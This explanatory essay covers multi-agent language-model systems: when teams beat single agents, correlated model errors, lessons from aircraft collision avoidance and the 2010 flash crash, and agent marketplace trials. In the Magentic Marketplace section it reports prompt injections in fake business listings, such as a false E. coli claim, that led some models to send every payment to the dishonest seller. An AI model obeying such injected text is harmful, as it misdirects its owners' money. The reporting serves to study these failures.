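To predict when a team does better than a lone agent, Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how much each factor contributes to success. Adding agents has a small positive effect (0.040), which shrinks as the lone agent's score rises (-0.236). The two cancel at 0.040 ÷ 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the average score, or about 45% success. Above that point, a team should do worse than a lone agent because there are fewer mistakes left to fix and coordination takes just as much effort.

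In 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the lone agent. GPT-5 nano, a small model, fixed 5% of the software bugs alone and 35% in a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 70% to 50%.

However, some results in the table don't fit the rule. Decentralised teams did better than lone agents on office tasks, even though lone agents scored well above 45%. On command-line tasks, where lone agents scored below 45%, centralised teams did much worse than they did.

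The statistics behind the rule are also weak. The estimate of 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from -0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be far from 45%. The rule depends on the shrinking effect, which is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for the tendency of results from the same benchmark to be similar (p = 0.105). The finding that systems succeed more often on tasks where a lone agent succeeds more often remains significant after this correction (p = 0.004), but that result is to be expected. The paper's conclusion nonetheless cites it as confirmation of the 45% rule.

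The 15 correct predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Each score came from only 20 tasks, and the comparison was between a single agent and the best of four teams. The best of four noisy scores will often beat a single one even if all five systems are equally good.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, identify a further problem. If a lone agent is unlucky on its 20 tasks, its score is too low, and the team's apparent gain is too high by the same amount. Low scores therefore go with large gains even if the lone agent's ability has no effect on the gain. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in lone agents' scores, each extra point on the lone agent's score will appear to reduce the team's gain by 0.2 points, even when there is no real effect.

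### A test with simulated customers

Yang and Shi then tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with a language model playing the customer. The team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the company's database and an adviser on company policy. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations. They capped the team's output at four times what a lone agent wrote in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile).

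The team did worse than the lone agent in 12 of the 13 pairings of model and company that passed basic checks, and tied in the other. In two of the pairings, the lone agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that the team would do better, but it scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower. Without the limit on writing, the team matched the lone agent in one of these two pairings, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the lone agent typically used, and was still 10 points behind in the other.

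Lone agents failed by wrongly changing the database in 55 of 1,950 conversations and teams in 43, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The usual argument for such a team is that an extra agent will prevent serious mistakes of this kind, such as cancelling the wrong booking. Teams failed in another 666 conversations because they ran out of budget.

This is strong evidence against the particular team tested, but weaker evidence against the 45% rule. The orchestrator didn't have the descriptions of the database tools, so 13% of its orders to change the database named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi later built a fix, and in a trial the agent carried out 13 of 18 orders exactly as written, but they didn't repeat the main experiment with it. They also tested only a centralised team, while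 the rule concerns the best of several kinds of team.

Other work from 2026 also favours single agents. Yang and Shi cite a comparison by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent was best or tied for best at every thinking budget except the smallest. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens.

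### What the figure of 17.2 measures

According to Kim and colleagues, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and a central checker reduces this to 4.4. Decentralised and hybrid teams fall in between, at 7.8 and 5.1. Lone agents failed on 53.4% of tasks overall, so even a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times their failure rate. The amplification figures therefore can't be ratios of failure rates.

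Error amplification in the ordinary sense is a team's error rate divided by a single agent's error rate on the same tasks. The study calls this the task-level measure and puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralised teams, the ratio calculated from average scores is 1.01.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level measures. A trace is the record of everything the agents wrote and did during an attempt. The figures estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused. For example, if one agent misreads a number and two others write pages based on it, the trace-level figure goes up a lot, but the team still fails only one task.

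The paper describes the trace-level measure in words, without a formula, and gives each arrangement a single value that it uses for all six benchmarks. In the regression, the measure had no detectable effect of its own on success (p = 0.658). The measure may be a useful sign of wasted effort, but a company deciding whether to trust a team's output should care more about the task-level ratio.

A separate count of factual errors shows the same pattern as the trace-level figures, but with a much smaller gap. Teams in which agents checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a lone agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more.

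### How teams fail

To sort the errors, Kim and colleagues build on a classification by Cemri and colleagues (2025), from a paper called *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. It lists 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, in three categories:

- **Specification:** the instructions or the division of work are wrong from the start. Asking an agent to check an inventory that everyone can see would be an example.
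- **Misalignment between agents:** agents misunderstand one another or work from conflicting information, as when a buyer's agent and an airline's agent mean different things by "refundable".
- **Verification:** nobody checks the result, or the check misses the error. The independent arrangement leaves out the check by design.

Centralised teams overlooked facts established earlier in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline. Hybrid teams, which were the most heavily connected, had more misread messages and clashes over who does what, at a rate of 12.4% compared with 1.8% in centralised teams. A shared protocol might reduce misunderstandings between agents, but it won't fix a badly divided task.

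### Three agents that each err 10% of the time

Suppose three agents each prepare one part of a report, each gets its part wrong 10% of the time, and any error spoils the whole report. The chance that all three parts are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, so the report fails 27.1% of the time.

A lone agent that wrote all three parts, with the same 10% risk on each, would also fail 27.1% of the time, so the team's failure rate doesn't yet show that it is worse than one agent. The team does worse only if dividing the work adds errors, and better only if someone catches errors.

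If a checker catches and corrects three in four errors, each part is wrong 2.5% of the time, and the report fails 1 - 0.975³ = 7.3% of the time. If it catches only half, the failure rate nearly doubles, to 14.3%.

Alternatively, all three agents could answer the same question and vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%, so the vote fails at most 2.8% of the time. But if the agents always make the same mistakes, the vote fails 10% of the time, and the second and third agents use more compute without improving accuracy.

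### Different models make many of the same mistakes

Correlated failure occurs when several agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, data or a supplier. A natural precaution is to use models from different companies. How much does this help?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from the Google and MIT one, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer somewhat more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, which suggests that errors may become more correlated as models improve.

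When models make the same errors, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but models with wrong answers often outvoted those that were right.

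Choosing among several models' answers cannot help when every answer is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Extrapolating from how often pairs of models fail together would have predicted only 2.3%, so a company that tests its agents two at a time could badly underestimate the risk that they all fail at once. The 5.2% figure is uncertain (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%) and comes from a preprint by a single author at a company.

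Extra models may add little to a numerical estimate when their errors are correlated. By a standard formula, N estimates whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as N ÷ (1 + (N - 1)ρ) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models. At that correlation, 30 estimates are equivalent to 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.591) = 1.65 independent ones, and even a million would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce correlated errors, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average error only slightly.

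The overlap is even stronger in forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. GPT-4o is an old model, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

The same problem affects checkers, because a checker that makes the same error as the agent it checks will approve it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models judged which of two answers was better. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 across different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges, so using different providers did not make the errors more independent. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one (a model that anyone can download and run) lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate on this test.

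Suppose, for illustration, that the three voting agents' errors had a correlation of 0.42. In a simple model where the agents are all right or all wrong together 42% of the time and err independently otherwise, the vote fails 0.42 × 10% + 0.58 × 2.8% = 5.8% of the time. Voting still helps, but the failure rate is about twice the 2.8% expected if errors were independent.

Correlation also matters when agents never work together. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to screen CVs and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has far fewer second chances than they would with 20 employers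 judging independently.

### How far the results carry

The regression accounts for only about 37% of the variation in success among configurations held back from the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the measurements of messages, overhead and errors add very little. The full equation also does worse on AIC, a score that penalises extra terms and for which lower is better (-236.3, against -238.8 for the simple equation).

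Choosing among arrangements is easier than predicting success rates, and Kim and colleagues report that their equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. It did less well on newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best at web research, but another team did better in all three cases.

With these newer models, the best teams did score higher than a lone agent, rising from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash. This fits the idea that teams help most where a lone agent is weak. If the 45% rule holds, teams will be worth using on fewer of today's tasks as models improve. But people also give better models harder tasks, and nobody has shown that the threshold stays at 45% when they do.

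The computing budgets seem to have been matched less closely than the design suggests. A lone agent could take at most 10 steps on a task, while the three workers in a centralised team could take up to 3 × 3 × 5 = 45. The two arrangements succeeded about equally often overall, but lone agents had roughly three times as many successes per token, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Part of the teams' gain on financial analysis may therefore come from doing more work. If the teams did have more resources, their losses in Minecraft are more striking.

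Finally, every agent in the experiment worked for the same operator, the singular setting described earlier. The researchers wrote all the instructions, gave the agents a common goal and could appoint one of them to check the rest. A traveller's assistant and an airline's sales agent have no common orchestrator, so the traveller and the airline would have to agree on who runs a central checker and what it may see before it could help them.

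## Two older automated networks: aircraft collision avoidance and electronic markets

Competing airlines have relied for decades on automated systems that coordinate with one another without a central checker. Electronic markets also connect competing firms' automated systems, but in May 2010 those systems' reactions to one another helped turn a large sale into a crash. Neither network used language models.

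### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

Airliners carry a collision avoidance unit as a last resort in case air traffic control fails to keep them apart. The technical standard is ACAS II (Airborne Collision Avoidance System), and nearly all the equipment in use is TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, puts the number of aircraft with TCAS II at 25,000 or more.

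The unit queries nearby aircraft by radio, and their transponders reply automatically. It works out each aircraft's distance and altitude from the replies, then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left. Two airliners that are 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds left. The unit typically warns pilots to look for the other aircraft 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, and gives an instruction such as "climb" or "descend" 15 to 35 seconds before it.

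If both aircraft get an instruction, one has to go up and the other down. The units arrange this as follows:

1. Before choosing a direction, each unit checks for a message from the other.
2. If there is none, it picks the direction that best fits the two flight paths. Suppose the first unit picks "climb". It sends the second a restriction, "do not pass above".
3. The second unit therefore picks "descend" and sends back the matching restriction.
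4. Both repeat their messages at least once a second until the danger is over.

Occasionally both units detect the threat at the same moment and select "climb". Every transponder has its own 24-bit address, and the unit with the higher address must then reverse its instruction.

EUROCONTROL remarks that "coordination" may be a misleading word for this, because the units only transmit their intended directions and don't negotiate. Either pair of opposite directions will usually work, so negotiation isn't needed. The units do need a common reference for altitude, so they all calculate it from the same standard air pressure, whatever setting the pilots have chosen on their own instruments. Four manufacturers sell TCAS II, and all of them use the same collision avoidance logic.

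The designers also avoided the problem that a network is worth little to its first members. According to a 2011 booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, designs from around 1970 protected an aircraft only against others with the same device. A later design used the transponders that airliners already carried for ground radar, so it immediately protected the first airline to install it against most other traffic.

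### ACAS X: computing the rules in advance

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand. For ACAS X, a newer family of systems that the FAA has funded since 2009, they specified the outcomes they wanted to avoid and had a computer work out the rules.

They start with a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assign a cost to each bad outcome: a very high one to a collision, and lower ones to an unnecessary alert or a reversed instruction. A method called dynamic programming then finds the action with the lowest expected cost in every situation. In general form:

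J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ]

Here s is the situation, a is an action (including doing nothing), C is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. J is the lowest expected cost from that point on.

For example, suppose the penalty is 1 point for an alert and 10,000 for a collision. If waiting another second raises the chance of a collision by 1 in 5,000, waiting adds 2 points on average, so the unit should alert now. If it raises the chance by only 1 in 50,000, waiting adds 0.2 points and the unit should stay silent.

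The results are stored in a large table, which the unit checks about once a second during flight. Because its sensors are imprecise, the unit accounts for a range of possible positions and speeds. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, uses the same coordination messages as TCAS II, so the two can work together even though they select manoeuvres differently.

Analysts measure the benefit by the risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. In a European study, the ratio was 4.9% for TCAS II, about a twentyfold reduction in risk, and between 3.7% and 4.2% for ACAS Xa. In 12 million simulated flight hours, ACAS Xa also reduced instructions to pilots from 1,624 to 638.

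These ratios come from models and cover only the logic, not problems such as poor tracking. An older European study estimated that fitting TCAS II to an aircraft cuts its collision risk by a factor of more than three, however many other aircraft have it. Both systems can also cause collisions, although the FAA's studies found that TCAS prevents far more near-collisions than it causes. EUROCONTROL considers the pilots' response the most important influence on how well TCAS II works.

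### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The TCAS units coordinated correctly, instructing the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. But the air traffic controller, who didn't know about either instruction, told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew obeyed him and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

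Something very similar had happened in Japan 17 months earlier. A Boeing 747 descended on a controller's instruction, although its TCAS unit called for a climb, and the other aircraft also descended, as its own unit instructed. The crews avoided a collision by swerving at the last moment, but 100 people were injured.

German investigators found that the rules in force in 2002 were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, afterwards made explicit that pilots must follow the collision avoidance system's instructions even if the controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots report "TCAS RA" (for "resolution advisory"), and the controller must then stop trying to change their flight path. The procedure still depends on people, and EUROCONTROL acknowledges that pilots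 don't always comply.

Engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse an instruction that wasn't working, but not if the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically as they converged. The next version, 7.1, checks whether its own aircraft is following the instruction. If one crew is flying opposite to its instruction, the units can reverse the other crew's instruction, as long as at least ten seconds have passed since the first instruction and at least four remain. With version 7.1, the Boeing at Überlingen might have been told to climb.

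The standard for version 7.1, which included this correction, came out in 2008, but the European Union did not require it on all large civil aeroplanes until December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. In the first five years after the collision, analysts found eight more cases in European airspace in which the old logic had failed in the same way.

### Who sets, tests and mandates the standard

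ICAO sets the worldwide requirements. Two non-profit organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, write the detailed performance standards that equipment must meet for certification. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, oversee the equipment's use. The FAA and EUROCONTROL run safety studies and monitor how the systems perform in service.

Governments then make the equipment compulsory. The US Congress did so for larger passenger aircraft after a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986. A worldwide mandate followed a 1996 collision in India that killed 349 people. An airline can't fly large aircraft in European airspace without the equipment, so collision avoidance is a federated setting with unusually strong common rules.

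Testing began long before either mandate. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled flights. The display was hidden from the pilots, so observers could see what the system would have told the crew without any risk that the crew would act on it. Developers also ran millions of simulated encounters. ACAS Xa went through similar studies before ICAO added it to the world standard in November 2022. Europe approved it in March 2025, though EUROCONTROL could not say at the time when the first aircraft would fly with it.

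### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, then quickly recovered most of the loss. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the index closed 348 points down. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the episode in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010).

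Investors were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. Mother Jones (2010) identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a firm in Kansas.

The firm's program set its selling rate at 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas a previous sale of this size by the same firm had taken more than five hours.

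The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and rarely hold a position for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then cut their holdings by about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, roughly 70 times the reduction in their holdings. With few other buyers, they were largely selling the same contracts to one another, which the CFTC and SEC call a "hot potato" effect.

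All this trading made the fund's program sell faster. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If the fast traders then pass contracts around until volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes this loop. The fund's program treated high volume as a sign of plentiful buyers, but volume was high partly because nobody wanted to keep the contracts.

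The price fell by about 3% in four minutes. Buyers withdrew, and by 2:45 their standing offers had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The price then dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28, a Chicago Mercantile Exchange safeguard called stop logic paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Stop logic pauses trading when filling such orders would move the price too far. When trading resumed, buyers returned, and the price steadied and then rose.

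The pause covered only one market. Some firms had been buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock exchanges. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares used programs that stopped trading automatically when prices moved too sharply. Stopping was a sensible way for each firm to protect itself, but together the firms left some shares with almost no buyers. Some trades went through at a cent a share and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

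### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' report put the large sale at the start of the chain of events. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million and less than 9% of trading during the sale. It described the sale as a genuine hedge (protection against losses elsewhere in the fund) and said its markets had functioned properly. *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010) also criticized the report for containing many graphs but few convincing explanations.

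CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a large customer. Its percentages are also weak evidence, because the total includes contracts that fast traders were passing among themselves. The fund's sale was a much larger share of the selling by investors who wanted to hold fewer contracts.

The role of the fast traders was equally controversial. In a survey the following month, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the day's volatility. But *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. This makes a rogue program an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the fast traders were harmless, because buying and quickly reselling, which can work well when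 there are many other buyers, can make a fall worse when there are few.

In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large orders that he never intended to fill, and alleged that these had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was no single culprit. This seems right to me as a description of the mechanism, in which the sale created the pressure and the programs' responses to one another turned it into a crash.

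### Safeguards since 2010

The first response was a trial in which stock exchanges stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price rose or fell by 10% within five minutes.

In 2013, the exchanges began a trial of a broader system, which the SEC made permanent in 2019. It keeps each share's price within a band around its recent average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The whole stock market also pauses when the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again at 13%, and closes for the day at 20%. The 7% pause happened four times in March 2020. Regulators also banned the placeholder quotes that had produced the one-cent trades, and required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them on.

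Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the price bands led to almost 1,300 halts. Traders struggled to price funds made up of a basket of shares when some of those shares weren't trading.

### Certified common rules and private strategies

Collision avoidance is the easier problem because everyone involved wants the same thing. No crew gains by sending a false "do not pass above", so the other aircraft's unit can act on the message without checking the motive. The main danger here is what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, and a good protocol can remove most of it.

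The fund manager in 2010 had a strong reason not to announce its plans, because other traders could have sold first and left it with a worse price. A shared message format would not have changed this. (Rival programs can also coordinate too well, by keeping prices high at customers' expense.)

Common rules also let developers test how aircraft units would behave together. They knew the logic on both sides of an encounter, so they could simulate it millions of times and look for failures. Trading firms, however, keep their strategies secret. An exchange can check that a firm's program sends valid orders, but it can't easily predict what hundreds of such programs will do when they all try to sell at once.

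A serious drawback of a common rule is that every aircraft that uses it shares any flaw in it. The missing reversal at Überlingen was a correlated failure in this sense. Trading firms' private strategies should in principle vary more, but in 2010 many firms' programs withdrew from the market at about the same time.

The two networks also differ in who can give instructions. Since the Überlingen collision, pilots who receive conflicting instructions have known which one to follow. In 2010, nobody could require a trading firm to keep buying. The exchange could only halt trading for everyone at once, and it could do that because every E-Mini order passed through its computers.

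### Where language-model agents differ

A TCAS unit can send only a few coordination messages, each with a fixed meaning. Agents that use A2A can send ordinary text, so no developer can test every message in advance. The text may also contain a prompt injection, whereas nobody can talk a TCAS unit into a different rule. (False radio signals are another matter, and EUROCONTROL does discuss the risks from fake satellite navigation data.)

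The agents are also less predictable. A language model can give different responses to the same request, and its maker may replace it within months. The certification process that took years to correct TCAS would have to become much faster or cover much less to keep up.

AI agents also have no equivalent of the 24-bit aircraft address, which works as a tie-breaker only because each aircraft has one and keeps it. On the open web, someone can create a thousand agents in an afternoon and use whichever identity wins the tie-break.

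A capable language-model agent might recognise that one cent is an absurd price for a large company's share and ask a person before selling, which the fund's program in 2010 had no way to do. But agents built on similar models could misread a situation in the same way at the same time.

The goals of the traveller's assistant and the airline's sales agent fall between the two cases. Both want the booking to go through, and a common rule like that of TCAS, such as a fixed meaning for "refundable", could work well for that part of the job. They have opposing interests in the price, so they will probably keep their strategies on it private. If thousands of such agents set off a spiral, a booking marketplace could pause every sale on its own platform. On the open web, no single exchange handles all their orders, so any equivalent of a trading pause would have to be applied somewhere else.

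## Market trials in which agents bargain for different owners

Microsoft has tested how agents for buyers and sellers bargain over prices in a simulated market, and Anthropic has done the same with real goods.

### Deals that aren't worth a person's time

Transaction costs are what people spend, apart from the price, on finding a seller, comparing offers and agreeing terms. Suppose Ana owns a lamp that is worth 4 euros to her and 12 to Ben. Selling it to him would make them 8 euros better off in total. If finding each other and haggling takes time worth 10 euros, they would lose 2 by trading, so Ana keeps the lamp. If their agents can do the same work for 1 euro, the sale goes ahead and leaves 7 euros to share.

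In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of search, communication and contracting. Many of these are labour costs, as Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) point out in slides for the same work, so AI might lower them a great deal.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect congestion, because agents will ask more often when asking costs less. If Ben's agent haggles with ten lamp owners and each conversation costs 1 euro, counting both sides, the total is back to 10 euros. Ben may not care, since the owners bear part of it. The Business Times column *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes an assistant that offered to phone an internet provider and ask for the retention team, hoping to get a lower bill. If every customer's assistant did this, providers would probably respond with agents of their own. Shahidi and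 colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

### Magentic Marketplace: simulated restaurants and contractors

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built so that assistants shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors, all invented. Assistants could search, message businesses and pay, and the businesses' agents could reply and propose orders.

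Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase as follows:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the items, so a dish that costs $11 on average has a value of $22. A customer who requires outdoor seating and pays $10 for the dish gains $12 if the restaurant has it and loses $10 if it doesn't. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses, and it is highest when every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all their requirements.

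When the assistants started with the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum welfare. Welfare was lower with a more realistic keyword search, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu. That rule ignores features, which an assistant could ask about, so the conversations seem to have helped.

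Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, the least affected model, by 44% for GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

This may be partly because assistants tended to accept the first offer they received. With three offers, random choice would select the first a third of the time. The models took it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third, so a business in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though in the smallest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, it was 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%).

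It is less clear how much this habit harmed customers. A companion test of search order used three identical businesses, and if these three offers were also identical, taking the first did no harm. The losses with longer lists are better evidence of harm, but Bansal and colleagues present the link between those losses and the habit only as a hypothesis.

They also gave some businesses dishonest descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about rivals. Two versions contained prompt injections, and the stronger one claimed that one competitor had an E. coli outbreak and that the FBI was investigating the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected and GPT-4.1 mostly resisted. The injections often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send every payment to the dishonest business. These models are all more than a year old, so their ranking matters less than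 the gap between the best and the worst.

### Project Deal: real goods and 69 colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system, without checking back with their owners.

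The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and handed over the goods, which included 19 ping-pong balls and a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. When asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The median price across all versions of the market was $12, so these were roughly the kind of deals that the transaction-cost argument is about. But Anthropic didn't run a market in which employees traded for themselves, so nobody knows how many of the 186 deals they would have made without agents.

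### When one side has a stronger model

Alongside the real market, Anthropic ran three others in which no goods changed hands. In one, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, as in the real market. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The p-value in this table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

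| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |

The average price was $20.05, so the price differences are about 12% to 13%. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates cover only completed deals. If Opus was also better at finding promising trades, the estimates overstate its skill at haggling.

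For example, suppose an item is worth $15 to the seller and $25 to the buyer. At a price of $20, each gains $5. If a stronger agent gets the seller $2.68 more, the seller gains $7.68 and the buyer $2.32. Both still benefit from the sale, but the buyer's gain has fallen by more than half.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices.

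Anthropic also concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is thin. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This split could easily be chance (p = 0.345), but a real preference could also go undetected in a sample this small. Participants gave deals a mean fairness rating of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals that were unfair in opposite directions would also average about 4.

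Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel, run in September. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books. After a five-minute chat, the agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because they knew too little about their owners. Anthropic re-ran the trading dozens of times and again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

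When an agent knows little about its owner, its choices depend on the model's own preferences. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* gave three Claude models the same 20 coffees and asked each model 50 times to choose one. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 picked a medium roast 48 times. A coffee seller's income could therefore depend on which model its customers' assistants use.

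### Could agents widen inequality?

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists worse inequality among the main risks of markets like these. But people already differ in how well they haggle, and an assistant could help those who are bad at it or hate it. In Project Deal, participants who asked their agents to be tough did no better than the rest, which gives this argument some support.

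But this helps only if both sides have similar models. An airline that sells thousands of tickets a day can justify paying for a much better model than a traveller who buys two a year.

One possible answer is to take the price out of the agents' hands. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) demonstrates a program that sets the price by a fixed rule. The seller's software submits the lowest acceptable price, S, under seal. The upper limit, U, is the buyer's secret ceiling or the list price, whichever is lower. If S is no higher than U, the program picks the price p that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

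(U − p) × (p − S)

The maximum is at p = (U + S) ÷ 2, halfway between the limits. For a holiday package with a list price of $1,050, a floor of $910 and a ceiling of $1,000, the price is $955, whichever models the two sides use.

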